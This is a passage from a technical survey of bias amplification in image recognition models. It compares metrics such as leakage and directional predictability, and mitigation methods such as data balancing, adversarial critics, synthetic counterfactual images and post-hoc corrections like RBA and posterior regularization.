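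The training algorithm seems to affect bias more than the loss does. Linear classifiers trained with stochastic gradient descent showed nearly the same bias with several different losses. But one of them, a support vector machine, showed little bias when trained with a different algorithm.

If excess weight on weak features causes the bias, removing those features should reduce it without lowering accuracy. Leino and colleagues first measure each feature's influence, meaning how strongly the model's output responds to it on average. Their more successful method keeps the features with the most influence towards each class and sets the weights of the rest to zero. They search for the number of features to keep for each class that minimizes bias without lowering accuracy on the training data. For a deep network, they apply the method only to the last layer.

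The table shows some of their results. Bias is the difference between the predicted and true shares of the more common class, in percentage points. The first two rows are deep networks, and the others are logistic regression models.

| Dataset | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA portraits ("attractive" or not) | 7.7 | 0.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
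| CIFAR-10 (bird or frog) | 1.8 | 0.4 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| Prostate | 47.3 | 10.0 | 52.7 | 90.2 |
| Smokers | 47.4 | 8.0 | 50.0 | 59.0 |
| Colon | 23.1 | 22.6 | 58.5 | 58.7 |
| Artificial data | 24.1 | 23.6 | 74.9 | 74.8 |

CelebA is the most relevant case for image models. The "attractive" label applies to about half of the portraits, so a preference for the majority class could hardly produce a bias of 7.7 points. The prostate result is less informative, because the original classifier was barely better than chance and the method may simply have repaired a failed model.

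The last row counts against the explanation. Leino and colleagues designed the artificial data to contain many weak features pointing the same way, yet their method hardly reduced the bias. A standard penalty that pushes small weights to zero reduced the bias to 5.7 points, but accuracy fell to 71.4%. Removing features clearly helps on some real datasets, but this does not prove that weak features caused the bias there.

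### Equal groups can still have unequal errors

Training can also widen differences between groups of equal size, even when no shortcut links the group to the label. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) derives this for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. It adds random projections to imitate neural networks of different sizes.

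Their measure compares one model $f$ trained on both groups with separate models $f_1$ and $f_2$ trained on one group each. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the errors on the two groups, the measure is

$$\frac{|R_2(f)-R_1(f)|}{|R_2(f_2)-R_1(f_1)|}$$

A value above 1 means that training a single model has widened the gap. In one example, this happened even though the groups were equally large. The groups followed different rules, and one linear model could not fit both. In models with more parameters than training examples, the amplification generally grew with training time and then levelled off. In smaller models, training on both groups usually narrowed the gap.

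Subramonian and colleagues also tested the theory on handwritten digits coloured red or green at random. They gave wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. As the theory predicted, a single network trained on both colours had a smaller gap in error between red and green digits than separate networks trained on each colour. This was because the cleaner red labels helped the single network classify the green digits.

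This measure captures differences in error, but a bias score is based on shares, which can change even when there is no difference in error. If a model gets the gender of 10% of female cooks and 10% of male cooks wrong, the gap in error is zero, but women's share of predicted cooks falls from 67% to about 64%. The theory therefore cannot show how much of the 0.032 in the imSitu posterior comes from the size of the model or the length of its training.

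## Why balancing the labels does not remove the bias

Balancing the labels removes a skew that training could exaggerate, but it does not always prevent bias amplification. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) balanced photographs of people so that each imSitu activity had equal numbers of women and men. By their measure, the classifier amplified bias about as much as before. Balancing did work on the inverted images that Hall and colleagues used, where amplification was zero whenever both groups had the same share of positive images.

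The 2017 score sums over activities that lean towards one gender, and balanced data has none. Wang and colleagues therefore measured leakage, which is how accurately a second classifier can predict a person's gender from the labels or a model's outputs.

### Measuring leakage

The second classifier, called the attacker, predicts the gender of the person in the photograph from only the activity label or the model's output. If the label is "cooking", its best prediction is "woman". Wang and colleagues trained and tested their attackers on equal numbers of women and men, so an attacker with no useful information would be right 50% of the time.

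Dataset leakage, $\lambda_D$, is the attacker's accuracy when it gets the true labels. Model leakage, $\lambda_M$, is the accuracy of another attacker that gets the model's outputs. The two are not directly comparable, because a model makes mistakes, and random mistakes hide gender. Wang and colleagues therefore corrupt the true labels at random until they are only as accurate as the model. They measure this accuracy $a$ with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Bias amplification is then

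$$\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a)$$

On imSitu, the attacker recovers gender from the true labels with 68.26% accuracy. The model is a ResNet-50 that predicts activities, not gender, and its F1 score is 40.11. When the true labels are corrupted until they have the same F1 score, the attacker's accuracy falls to 56.46%. Its accuracy from the model's outputs is 76.93%, and the difference of 20.47 points is the amplification.

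The attacker thus predicts gender better from the outputs of an often mistaken model than from the correct labels. Part of the reason may be that the labels provide only a single activity, while the model provides a raw score for every activity. If "babysitting" also scores fairly high for a photograph of cooking, that score gives a hint about gender that the label "cooking" lacks. Leakage therefore measures how much the scores reveal about gender, so the 20.47 points cannot be compared with the 0.042 that Zhao and colleagues found in top predictions.

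Wang and colleagues also compared the CRF, which scores gender and activity jointly, with the ResNet-50, which never predicts gender. The 2017 study had no such comparison. The CRF's amplification was 21.85 points, only slightly more than the ResNet-50's, so by this measure joint scoring is not the main cause. It made more difference on COCO, where amplification was 12.85 points for the CRF and 9.93 for the ResNet-50.

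### Equal numbers of women and men

Wang and colleagues balanced imSitu by discarding images of the more common gender until the ratio between the genders was within a set limit for every activity. All figures below are percentages or percentage points, except the number of images.

| Largest ratio allowed | Training images | Leakage, true labels | Leakage, model | Leakage, labels at the model's accuracy | Amplification | F1 |
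|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 24,301 | 68.26 | 76.93 | 56.46 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| 3 to 1 | 21,143 | 68.11 | 75.79 | 55.98 | 19.81 | 37.64 |
| 2 to 1 | 19,149 | 68.15 | 75.46 | 55.74 | 19.72 | 36.41 |
| 1 to 1 | 14,684 | 53.99 | 74.83 | 53.20 | 21.63 | 33.94 |

When the labels are balanced by gender, the true labels are almost useless for predicting a person's gender. But gender can still be predicted correctly from the model's outputs about three times in four, only 2.1 percentage points less often than before balancing. Amplification, the gap between these two rates, rises slightly because the rate for the true labels falls by more than 2.1 points. The rise is barely larger than the uncertainty in the estimates, so it isn't good evidence that balancing makes the problem worse.

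Balancing removed 40% of the training images and lowered F1 by 6 points. On COCO, balancing required discarding 73% of the images, and bias amplification rose from 9.93 to 10.37 points.

### Cues that nobody labelled

Wang and colleagues think the model relies on things in the photographs that have no label and so can't be balanced. In their example, if children often appear in cooking scenes, a model can learn to associate children with cooking. Because children also appear with women more often than with men, the model will then label women as cooking too often.

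Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of women and 100 of men for each of two activities, cooking and repairing. In the cooking photographs, children appear with 30 of the women and 15 of the men. In the repairing photographs, they appear with 10 of the women and 5 of the men, so three out of four photographs with a child show cooking. If the model answers "cooking" whenever it sees a child, it mislabels 10 of the women who are repairing something but only 5 of the men, even though the labels are balanced.

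Wang and colleagues did not test this by labelling the children, but there is plenty of evidence that such cues exist. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) hid parts of COCO photographs and trained classifiers to predict gender from the rest. They call any visual cue that correlates with the gender labels a gender artifact. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random photograph labelled "female" as more likely female than a random one labelled "male". Guessing would give 50%.

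| What the classifier gets | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4 |
| The person on a black background | 92.7 |
| The scene with the person's outline blacked out | 79.6 |
| A list of the labelled objects | 75.4 |
| The scene with a black box over the person | 70.8 |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8 |
| The size and position of a box around the person | 58.0 |
| The average amounts of red, green and blue | 58.0 |

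A model can predict the gender label better than chance from just the three numbers that give an image's average colour. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because many photographs of men show grassy sports fields, while those of women are more often close-ups. People labelled female fill 18% of the image on average, compared with 13% for people labelled male.

Balancing the labels directly affects only the list of objects. The other cues also appear outside COCO. A classifier trained on COCO photographs in which a box covered the person reached 60.7% on OpenImages, another large collection.

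Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) found similar cues in four collections that researchers use to test vision-language models, which they report in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*. They sampled equal numbers of women and men from each collection. A small network given only a list of detected objects still guessed the gender correctly for 71% to 81% of the images. They balanced only the total numbers of women and men, not the numbers for each object, so this does not repeat the imSitu experiment.

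They also changed the surroundings but not the person. Blacking out 10% of the objects shifted the bias score of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by an average of 20.1%. Scores on such collections therefore partly measure how a model responds to the scene. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a collection without these cues, because many of them, such as colour and background, are nearly impossible to annotate.

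### Training against a critic

Wang and colleagues then tried to remove gender from the features that the classifier uses. They attached a second network, the critic, to one layer of the ResNet-50. From that layer's output $h_i$ for photograph $i$, the critic $c$ tries to predict the gender $g_i$. Training adjusts it to minimise its loss:

$$\sum_i L_c\left(c(h_i), g_i\right)$$

The classifier $p$ trains on its own loss minus the critic's, where $X_i$ is the photograph and $Y_i$ its true label:

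$$L_p=\sum_i\left[L\left(p(X_i),Y_i\right)-\lambda L_c\left(c(h_i),g_i\right)\right]$$

The first term rewards identifying the activity correctly, and the second rewards features from which the critic cannot predict gender. The weight $\lambda$, which does not denote leakage here, sets how much the second term counts.

Training has three stages:

1. The classifier's final layer learns the activities until its performance stops improving.
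2. The critic learns to predict gender from the classifier's features. A critic that could only guess would give the classifier no useful guidance about what to remove.
3. Both networks train together. The critic stays fixed during each update of the classifier, and every batch gives it equal numbers of women and men.

The researchers tried the critic on the last block of convolutional layers, on the block before it, and on the image itself. In the image version, another network learns a mask that hides pixels, and an extra term in the loss keeps the masked image close to the original.

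They compared these versions with simply blacking out the face or the whole person. Amplification is in percentage points.

| Method | imSitu amplification | imSitu F1 | COCO amplification | COCO F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20.47 | 40.11 | 9.93 | 53.75 |
| Face blacked out | 19.78 | 37.29 | 9.29 | 51.81 |
| Person's outline blacked out | not tested | not tested | 5.96 | 48.72 |
| Black box over the person | 10.08 | 22.75 | 5.29 | 41.81 |
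| Critic on the image | 15.49 | 36.88 | 8.02 | 52.82 |
| Critic on the second-to-last block | 16.24 | 38.35 | 6.54 | 51.08 |
| Critic on the last block | 6.63 | 37.85 | 4.57 | 52.54 |
| Balanced data | 21.63 | 33.94 | 10.37 | 42.89 |
| Balanced data and critic on the last block | 4.64 | 30.37 | 2.51 | 38.98 |

Applied to the last block, the critic removed about two thirds of the amplification on imSitu and more than half on COCO, but lowered F1 by 2.3 and 1.2 points respectively. The corpus-level constraints that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2017 did not reduce leakage on COCO.

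Blacking out faces barely reduced the amplification, presumably because hair, clothes and posture remain visible. Covering the whole person with a box halved the amplification on imSitu, but it also hid much of the evidence for the activity, such as the spoon in a cook's hand, and F1 fell by 17 points. The remaining amplification is consistent with the scene also containing gender cues.

Meister and colleagues found that 76.8% of the pixels the image version of the critic removed on COCO were in the background. They take this as evidence that the method hides information needed to recognise objects. It does hide some, since it masked about a fifth of the background. But by their measurements, a person fills less than a fifth of a typical photograph, so the mask seems to have covered people at a higher rate than their surroundings. The image version they examined also removed much less bias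 than the critic on the last block.

The critic can also increase bias in the gender predictions themselves, which is a bigger problem for role labelling. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang compared several corrections on models that had to predict gender as well as the other labels. On imSitu, training with a critic raised the 2017 score from 0.025 to 0.041 and lowered mean average precision from 67.1% to 58.1%. On COCO, activity-to-gender amplification rose from 0.022 to 0.070. A model that can no longer use the person's appearance but must still predict a gender probably relies on the scene, as models do when a mask hides the person. Adversarial removal is therefore better suited to a system that reports only the activity than to a role labeller that fills the agent slot with "woman" or "man".

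### Combinations of labels

Some of the cues that survive balancing are combinations of labels. In imSitu, most people unloading things are men, and so are most people indoors, but most people unloading things indoors are women. The men tend to unload packages outside, and the women tend to unload laundry or dishes inside.

Zhao, Andrews and Xiang extended the bias score to cover combinations of labels. Their multi-attribute score treats each set of labels as a single activity, and averages the absolute change from the training data to the predictions over every set that occurs in both training and test data. In an artificial example with handwritten digits, they marked the corners of the images so that each mark appeared equally often with both groups, but one pair of marks appeared with a particular group 80% of the time. This rose to 92% in the predictions, but the single-label scores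 missed the increase and were all zero.

When images of the less common gender in imSitu were repeated until each label was balanced on its own, the average absolute change was 0.013 for single labels and 0.180 for combinations of labels. Chance accounts for some of this difference, because combinations occur in fewer images and random changes don't cancel out when absolute values are averaged. In the same study's comparison of correction methods, this kind of balancing lowered the overall multi-attribute score on imSitu only from 0.375 to 0.358.

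Unlike leakage, this score can show which combination is responsible, such as unloading things indoors. But it cannot detect the effect of children or anything else that has no label. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang also consider it infeasible to balance all the combinations, because their number grows so quickly.

### Turning the attacker round

Leakage also does not distinguish gender-to-activity amplification from activity-to-gender amplification. Tokas and colleagues separate the two with directional predictability amplification (DPA), which always gives the attacker a true label. To measure gender-to-activity amplification, one attacker predicts the true activity from the person's true gender, and another predicts the model's answer from the same information. If the model's answers are easier to predict, the model has strengthened the link. With $\Psi_D$ for the first attacker's success and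 $\Psi_M$ for the second's,

$$\text{DPA}_{A\to T}=\frac{\Psi_M-\Psi_D}{\Psi_M+\Psi_D}$$

For the other direction, the attackers use the true activity to predict either the true gender or the model's guess about it. As with leakage, random errors are first added to the true labels to make those labels only as accurate as the model's predictions.

Tokas and colleagues tested DPA by adding a hidden cue to COCO photographs, using equal numbers of women and men, with and without sinks. They set one pixel to a fixed value more often in photographs of men with sinks than of women with sinks, and did the reverse in photographs without sinks. As this gap between the genders grew from 5 to 20 percentage points, DPA rose from 0.083 to 0.138, while leakage and the ordinary directional measure stayed at zero.

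They also analyzed the internal features of nine classifiers on balanced imSitu data and ranked the classifiers by how strongly gender influenced the predicted activity. DPA, unlike leakage, produced exactly the same ranking. But the largest DPA score was only 0.0034 on a scale that runs to 1, so the measured amplification was very small.

Dividing by the sum makes DPA sensitive to the initial bias in the data. A rise in $\Psi$ from 0.90 to 0.95 gives a score of about 0.03, but a rise from 0 to 0.05 gives the maximum score of 1. Tokas and colleagues consider this an advantage, because they find new bias in unbiased data more worrying. However, a rise from 0 to 0.001 would also score 1. DPA also gives one figure for all activities together, so the strengthening of a stereotype about cooking could cancel out the weakening of one about gardening.

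### How much depends on the attacker

A poor attacker may miss gender information that is there. Wang and colleagues therefore call each leakage figure a lower bound. Amplification is calculated as the difference between two such figures, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

They tried seven attackers on the outputs of the COCO classifier. The attackers had one to four layers and were trained on between a quarter and all of the training data. Their accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 71.0%, which they call robust. That 2.5-point spread is small compared with the 20 points of amplification on imSitu, but it is about a quarter of the 9.93 points on COCO.

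Results from different teams disagree far more. Tokas and colleagues also measured leakage on balanced COCO data, with the same numbers of women and men as Wang and colleagues. Their amplification scores were between 0.0006 and 0.0028, compared with Wang and colleagues' 0.10 (10.37 points). They used a newer classifier, only 12 types of object and a different attacker, and may have scored the attacker's success differently. One possible explanation is that they gave the attacker the model's final labels instead of its raw scores. Balancing may make the final labels nearly neutral while the raw scores still reveal gender. The evidence that balancing leaves amplification unchanged is therefore much stronger for a model's raw scores than for its final labels.

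The choice of attacker can even change how models rank on bias. For captions, researchers replace words such as "man" and "she" with a neutral placeholder and have the attacker guess the gender from the rest of the sentence. The usual leakage score, LIC, is the attacker's success on the model's captions minus its success on human-written ones. In *Measuring directional bias amplification in image captions using predictability*, Nair, Tokas and colleagues (2025) computed LIC for eight captioning models with three kinds of attacker. Oscar scored as the most biased of the eight with one attacker and the least biased with another.

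Their own measure, DPAC, applies the idea of DPA to captions. It measures how objects affect the guess about gender by hiding the objects instead of the gender words, so "he is eating carrots" loses "carrots". LIC replaces any word the captioning model never uses with an "unknown" marker, which can turn "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" into the same phrase. DPAC instead substitutes the closest word the model does use, so "blueberry" might become "fruit".

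DPAC ranked the eight models identically with all three attackers when measuring how objects influenced gender. It showed that all eight amplified bias in this direction but reduced it when gender influenced the objects. The ranking could still be wrong, especially since the three attackers were fairly similar networks. DPAC also ignores verbs, so it treats a man eating a steak and a man cooking one as the same case. This makes it a poor fit for visual semantic role labelling, where the activity matters most.

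### When rebalancing works

Balancing can work when the misleading cue is known and labelled. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) includes a test on handwritten digits whose colours are linked to their class. Balancing the colours improved the classifier, and helped more when the link was stronger.

Studies of face photographs give mixed results, though they measure errors in recognising gender, not stereotypes about activities. Bahiru and Sinshaw (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, trained classifiers on the two most balanced of five face datasets, and both still misclassified women more often than men. In response, the researchers built a dataset that equalises 189 combinations of age, race and gender. In *Fairness Without Labels* (2025), a classifier predicted the gender of unlabelled faces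 and was then trained on equal numbers of predicted women and men. This cut the accuracy gap between the genders by 44% and raised overall accuracy.

### The same scene with a woman and a man

Image generators offer a way to balance cues that have no labels. If every scene appears once with a woman and once with a man, its objects, colours and layout no longer indicate gender. *Balancing the Picture* (2023) changed the gender of people in COCO photographs using an image editor that follows written instructions. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) limited the changes to part of each image, to give the generator less chance to add its own stereotypes.

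In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) measured how such images affect leakage. They cut the person out of each COCO photograph and used a generator to fill the gap with a woman or a man. For each gender, they made 30 versions and kept the one that best matched the description, the surrounding objects and the original colours. They then trained a ResNet-50 to name the objects in real photographs.

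| Training data or method | Mean average precision (%) | Amplification by leakage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 66.4 | 13.4 |
| Balanced by discarding images | 58.3 | 12.2 |
| Balanced by repeating images | 62.6 | 9.7 |
| Critic | 63.3 | 3.3 |
| Real photographs plus generated people | 66.9 | 8.1 |
| Generated people only | 66.0 | 7.5 |

Discarding images did little to reduce the amplification, as in the earlier study, but repeating them removed about a quarter of it, so balancing the labels sometimes helps. Using generated people removed 44% with almost no loss of precision. The critic removed the most but lowered precision more. Two newer networks gave similar results, except that discarding images did not help one of them at all.

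The generated scenes were not identical for women and men, which may explain some of the remaining leakage. Human raters found that the objects near the person matched the original in only 57% of the selected images, compared with 9% without the selection step.

Mixing real and generated images created a new shortcut. COCO contains more men, so most of the added images showed women, and a model could learn to associate traces of the generator with women. To test this, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues had the generator repaint one random body part in each test photograph. The true ratio of men to women stayed at 2.3, but the ratio predicted by the model trained on mixed images fell from 3.7 to 1.5. For a model trained only on generated people, the predicted ratio hardly changed, from 1.9 to 1.8, because the training images of both genders had the same traces.

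Synthetic images can also help without retraining. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) tested models that write captions after seeing a few captioned examples in the prompt. Replacing the example photographs with generated images reduced gender bias and left caption quality about the same. Most models also mentioned gender less often, but bias fell even among captions that did mention it.

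## Correcting the predictions of a trained model

Balancing the data, training against a critic and adding generated images all require training a new model. Keeping the trained model and adjusting its predictions takes less computation. Zhao and colleagues proposed such a correction, Reducing Bias Amplification (RBA), together with the 2017 score. It sets limits, which they call corpus-level constraints, on the gender ratio across a whole set of predictions.

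### A limit on each activity's ratio

RBA tries to keep the share of men among an activity's predicted agents within 0.05 of their share in the training data. Let $M_v$ and $W_v$ be the numbers of images that the model labels with activity $v$ and with a man or a woman as agent. The limits are

$$b^*_v-\gamma \;\le\; \frac{M_v}{M_v+W_v} \;\le\; b^*_v+\gamma$$

where $b^*_v$ is the men's share in training and $\gamma$ is the margin of 0.05. Men are 33% of the cooks in the training set, so between 28% and 38% of the predicted cooks must be men. With a lower and an upper limit for each of the 212 verbs, there are 424 limits in total.

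A role labeller normally finds the best label for each image separately. That no longer works, because the label one photograph can take now depends on the labels of all the others. RBA therefore chooses all the labels together:

$$\max_{\{y^i\}}\;\sum_i f(y^i,i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad A\sum_i y^i\le 0$$

Here $y^i$ is the label of image $i$, written as a list of zeros and ones, and $f(y^i,i)$ is its log-probability. Each row of $A$ expresses one limit as a sum. For example, the lower limit for cooking becomes $0.28(M+W)-M\le 0$. Each man counts as −0.72 and each woman as +0.28, so the total is positive when there are too few men.

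Zhao and colleagues solve this problem with Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces the limits with penalties. A general-purpose solver could also handle it in principle, but not easily with thousands of test images.

### How the penalties work

Each limit $j$ gets a multiplier $\lambda_j\ge 0$, which sets the penalty for breaking it:

$$L(\lambda,\{y^i\})=\sum_i f(y^i,i)-\sum_j\lambda_j A_j\sum_i y^i$$

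Rush and Collins (2014), in *A Tutorial on Dual Decomposition and Lagrangian Relaxation for Inference*, explain why this is easier to solve. The penalty is a sum over labels, so it only adds a fixed number to each label's score. The model's original algorithm can then use the adjusted scores to find the best label for each image separately. For cooking, a multiplier $\lambda$ on the lower limit adds $0.72\lambda$ to the score for "man" and subtracts $0.28\lambda$ from the score for "woman" in every image.

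The right multipliers are unknown at the start, so RBA finds them in a loop:

1. Set all the multipliers to zero.
2. Label every image using the adjusted scores.
3. Count the men and women for each activity and update each multiplier:
$$\lambda_j\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\;\lambda_j+\eta\,A_j\sum_i y^i\Big)$$
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions meet every limit, or stop after 100 rounds.

The step size $\eta$ is 0.1. A multiplier grows while the predictions break its limit and shrinks towards zero when they are strictly within it. The loop never uses the true labels of the test images.

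### Ten photographs of cooking

Suppose a model labels ten photographs as cooking. Subtracting the score for "man" from the score for "woman" in each photograph gives gaps of 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, −0.5 and −2.0 (invented numbers). The model labels the eight cooks with positive gaps as women and the other two as men, so men are 20% of the cooks, below the lower limit of 28%.

The predictions would need to include 2.8 men to meet the limit, so they are short by 0.8. Each update then raises the multiplier by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Raising the score for "man" by $0.72\lambda$ and lowering the score for "woman" by $0.28\lambda$ reduces every gap by $\lambda$.

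| Updates so far | Multiplier | Gap that started at 0.2 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 7 | 3 |

After three updates, the label of one photograph changes from "woman" to "man". Men are now 30% of the cooks, which is within the limits, so the loop stops.

The scores are log-probabilities, so a gap of 0.2 means that the model gives "woman" 55% and "man" 45%, while a gap of 3.0 means 95% and 5%. RBA changes the least certain label first because that lowers the total score the least. If the model is well calibrated, changing the label with the 0.2 gap reduces its chance of being correct by 10 percentage points, compared with 90 points for the label with the 3.0 gap.

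For these photographs, RBA has the same effect as moving the threshold for gender. The model now predicts "woman" only if the probability of that label is above 56%, instead of 50%. Each activity has its own threshold.

The margin matters because a small number of images cannot match every ratio. Ten cooks cannot be exactly 33% men, and without a margin the loop would keep switching the photograph with a gap of 0.4 between "woman" and "man". Even with the margin, some activities may have no solution, because four cooks, for example, can be 25% or 50% men but nothing in between.

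Rush and Collins prove that if the loop finds labels that meet a set of exact constraints, no other labels that meet them have a higher total score. RBA allows a range of ratios, so its guarantee is slightly weaker. In the example, the general theory guarantees only that the total score is within 0.048 of the best possible, although the solution is actually the best.

The example keeps the activity fixed, but RBA can also change it. If the model had scored "man grilling" only slightly above "man cooking" for a photograph, raising the score for "man cooking" could change the predicted activity to cooking. The ratio for cooking would then improve without any change to a gender label.

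### What RBA achieved

The table shows the results for the CRFs that Zhao and colleagues trained. Accuracy means role accuracy for imSitu and mean average precision for COCO.

| | Mean amplification before | After | Outside the margin before | After | Accuracy before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu, development | 0.050 | 0.024 | 154 | 107 | 24.07 | 23.97 |
| imSitu, test | 0.042 | 0.025 | 149 | 102 | 24.14 | 24.01 |
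| COCO, development | 0.032 | 0.022 | 40 | 24 | 45.27 | 45.19 |
| COCO, test | 0.040 | 0.021 | 38 | 16 | 45.40 | 45.38 |

On the test images, RBA removed 40.5% of the amplification for imSitu and 47.5% for COCO, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, errors about gender barely affect these accuracy figures, because the agent is only one of up to six roles in imSitu and the COCO figure is an average over object categories.

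After the correction, nearly half of the imSitu verbs were still outside the margin, including cooking, where the men's share rose only from 16% to 20%. Chance differences between the training and test images can't explain this, because the limits apply directly to the predictions.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to meet all the limits in practice. RBA was least effective for activities with little skew in the training data. They suspect that the bias for these activities lies in the images themselves, so applying the same adjustment to every image has less effect. But a large enough multiplier would eventually make the model label every cook as a man, so the ratio alone should usually be reachable. The fixed step size and the cap of 100 rounds may also have contributed to the difficulty, though they didn't test this.

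RBA did worse in a later comparison by Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, who applied it to ordinary image classifiers using the settings from the 2017 paper. On imSitu, the 2017 score moved from 0.025 to −0.014, but mean average precision fell from 67.1% to 54.7%. On COCO, mean average precision fell from 53.4% to 50.7% and the 2017 score rose from −0.006 to 0.038, so RBA created amplification where there had been almost none.

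They also measured activity-to-gender amplification for combinations of labels, using absolute changes. RBA roughly doubled this amplification on imSitu, from 0.206 to 0.407. Limits on single activities don't control combinations such as unloading things indoors. The original settings may also have suited these classifiers poorly, so the results don't show how well RBA would work after tuning.

### A simpler correction for a different goal

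*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019) compared RBA with a simpler method on altered CIFAR-10 photographs, with colour standing in for gender. In the training set, five of the ten classes were 95% colour and 5% greyscale, and the other five were the reverse. In the test set, every class was half colour and half greyscale.

The simpler method, called prior shift, starts with a model that gives a probability to each combination of class $y$ and colour $d$. It multiplies each probability by the combination's expected frequency at test time, divided by its frequency in training:

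$$P_{\text{test}}(y,d\mid x)\propto P_{\text{train}}(y,d\mid x)\,\frac{P_{\text{test}}(y,d)}{P_{\text{train}}(y,d)}$$

This makes common combinations less probable and rare ones more probable. The same trained model was 87.3% accurate without correction, 88.6% with RBA and 90.3% with prior shift. An ordinary classifier trained to predict only the class, not the colour, reached 88.5%. Using RBA after prior shift raised accuracy only to 90.4%.

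Prior shift also works on one image at a time, whereas RBA must process the whole test set before it can give any answer. On this evidence, prior shift is the better method when the training data has a skew that the test data lacks. But it cannot replace RBA in the original imSitu task, because the 2017 study assumed that the training and test ratios were the same. In that case, the fraction in the formula is 1 and prior shift changes nothing.

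### Correcting the probabilities

RBA adjusts the labels a model chooses, but the CRF's posterior distribution is also more skewed than its training data. Jia and colleagues correct the posterior in three steps using posterior regularization, an existing technique for imposing constraints on a model's probabilities.

First, they define a feasible set $Q$, which contains every distribution that keeps each activity's gender ratio close enough to the training ratio:

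$$Q=\{q:\;|B(q,v)-b^*_v|\le\gamma\ \text{ for every activity } v\}$$

$B(q,v)$ is the men's share that they use to measure amplification in the posterior, so it adds up probabilities instead of counting labels.

Next, they look for the distribution in $Q$ that is closest to the model's own distribution $p$. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$q^*=\arg\min_{q\in Q}\;\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

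This keeps as much as possible of what the model learned. The solution is a reweighting of the original probabilities, which they can calculate for each image separately:

$$q^*(y^i,i)=\frac{p(y^i,i)\,\exp\!\left(-\lambda^*\cdot\phi^i(y^i)\right)}{Z^i(\lambda^*)}$$

The features $\phi^i$ are the same coefficients that RBA uses. With a margin of 0.05, the feature for cooking's lower limit is −0.72 for a man cooking, 0.28 for a woman cooking and 0 for any other activity. The multipliers $\lambda^*$ again set the strength of the correction, and $Z^i$ makes the probabilities for each image add up to 1. The model outputs the most probable label under $q^*$.

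For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that a model assigns a photograph probabilities of 60% for a woman cooking, 30% for a man cooking and 10% for baking, and that the multiplier is 0.5. The formula multiplies the woman's probability by $e^{-0.14}$, or 0.87, and the man's by $e^{0.36}$, or 1.43. After rescaling, the probabilities are 49.6%, 40.9% and 9.5%. The man's probability rises by more than ten points, but the top prediction is still a woman cooking.

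On imSitu, this correction changed the mean amplification in the posterior from 0.032 to −0.005 and reduced the number of activities outside the 0.05 margin from 109 to 5. One likely reason so few violations remained is that Jia and colleagues used a stricter margin of 0.001 when solving for the multipliers, to get a better solution. Another is that probabilities change smoothly with the multipliers, while the label counts in RBA jump each time a label changes.

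The effect on top predictions was smaller. Their amplification fell by 31%, from 0.097 to 0.067, while accuracy went from 23.2% to 23.1%. The ten cooking photographs show why so much amplification can remain. If the model is certain that all ten show cooking, its probabilities for "man" add up to 3.4, which is 34% of the cooks. That is within the 0.05 margin, so posterior regularization would leave these photographs unchanged, even though only two of the ten top predictions are men.

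Posterior regularization therefore suits a system that reports probabilities or passes them to another program. A system that must output one label per image and aims to match the training ratio also needs its labels corrected.

### One threshold for the whole dataset

For COCO, Wang and Russakovsky got a better average than RBA by adjusting only the threshold for labelling a person as a man. The 2017 model labelled too many people as men. They used separate validation images to choose a new threshold at which the share of people labelled as men matched the share in the training data. With 1,000 validation images and a share of 71.2%, for example, the 712 people with the highest scores for "man" would get that label.

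The new threshold cut the amplification on the test images from 0.040 to 0.001, compared with 0.021 for RBA. Once the threshold is set, the model can also label new images one at a time.

The threshold may not have fixed every object, even though the average is close to zero. A higher threshold for "man" can only reduce the number of men predicted, whatever the object. This lowers the score for objects that lean towards men, which are the large majority, but raises it for those that lean towards women. The original model already exaggerated the share of women with knives, forks and spoons, and the new threshold would tend to increase that share further.

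The same method would probably work less well on imSitu, where only 64.6% of verbs lean towards men. If a new threshold lowered the men's share by the same amount for every verb, the score would fall for verbs that lean towards men and rise for verbs that lean towards women, and these changes would largely cancel. Removing the average amplification of 0.042 would then require lowering the men's share by about 14 percentage points, which would skew the predictions for cooking even more towards women. RBA avoids this by setting a separate adjustment for each verb.

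### Gender information that remains in the model

None of these corrections changes the features the model extracts from an image. Wang and colleagues tested RBA on COCO with their measure of leakage, which is how much more accurately an attacker can predict gender from a model's outputs than from labels with enough random errors to match the model's accuracy.

| COCO model | Amplification by leakage (points) | F1 |
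|---|---|---|
| CRF | 12.85 | 52.53 |
| CRF with RBA | 13.15 | 51.28 |
| CRF trained with a critic | 4.81 | 51.48 |

RBA left the leakage essentially unchanged. The rise of 0.3 points is much smaller than the differences between attackers in the same study. Training with a critic removed more than 60% of the leakage, with a similar drop in F1.

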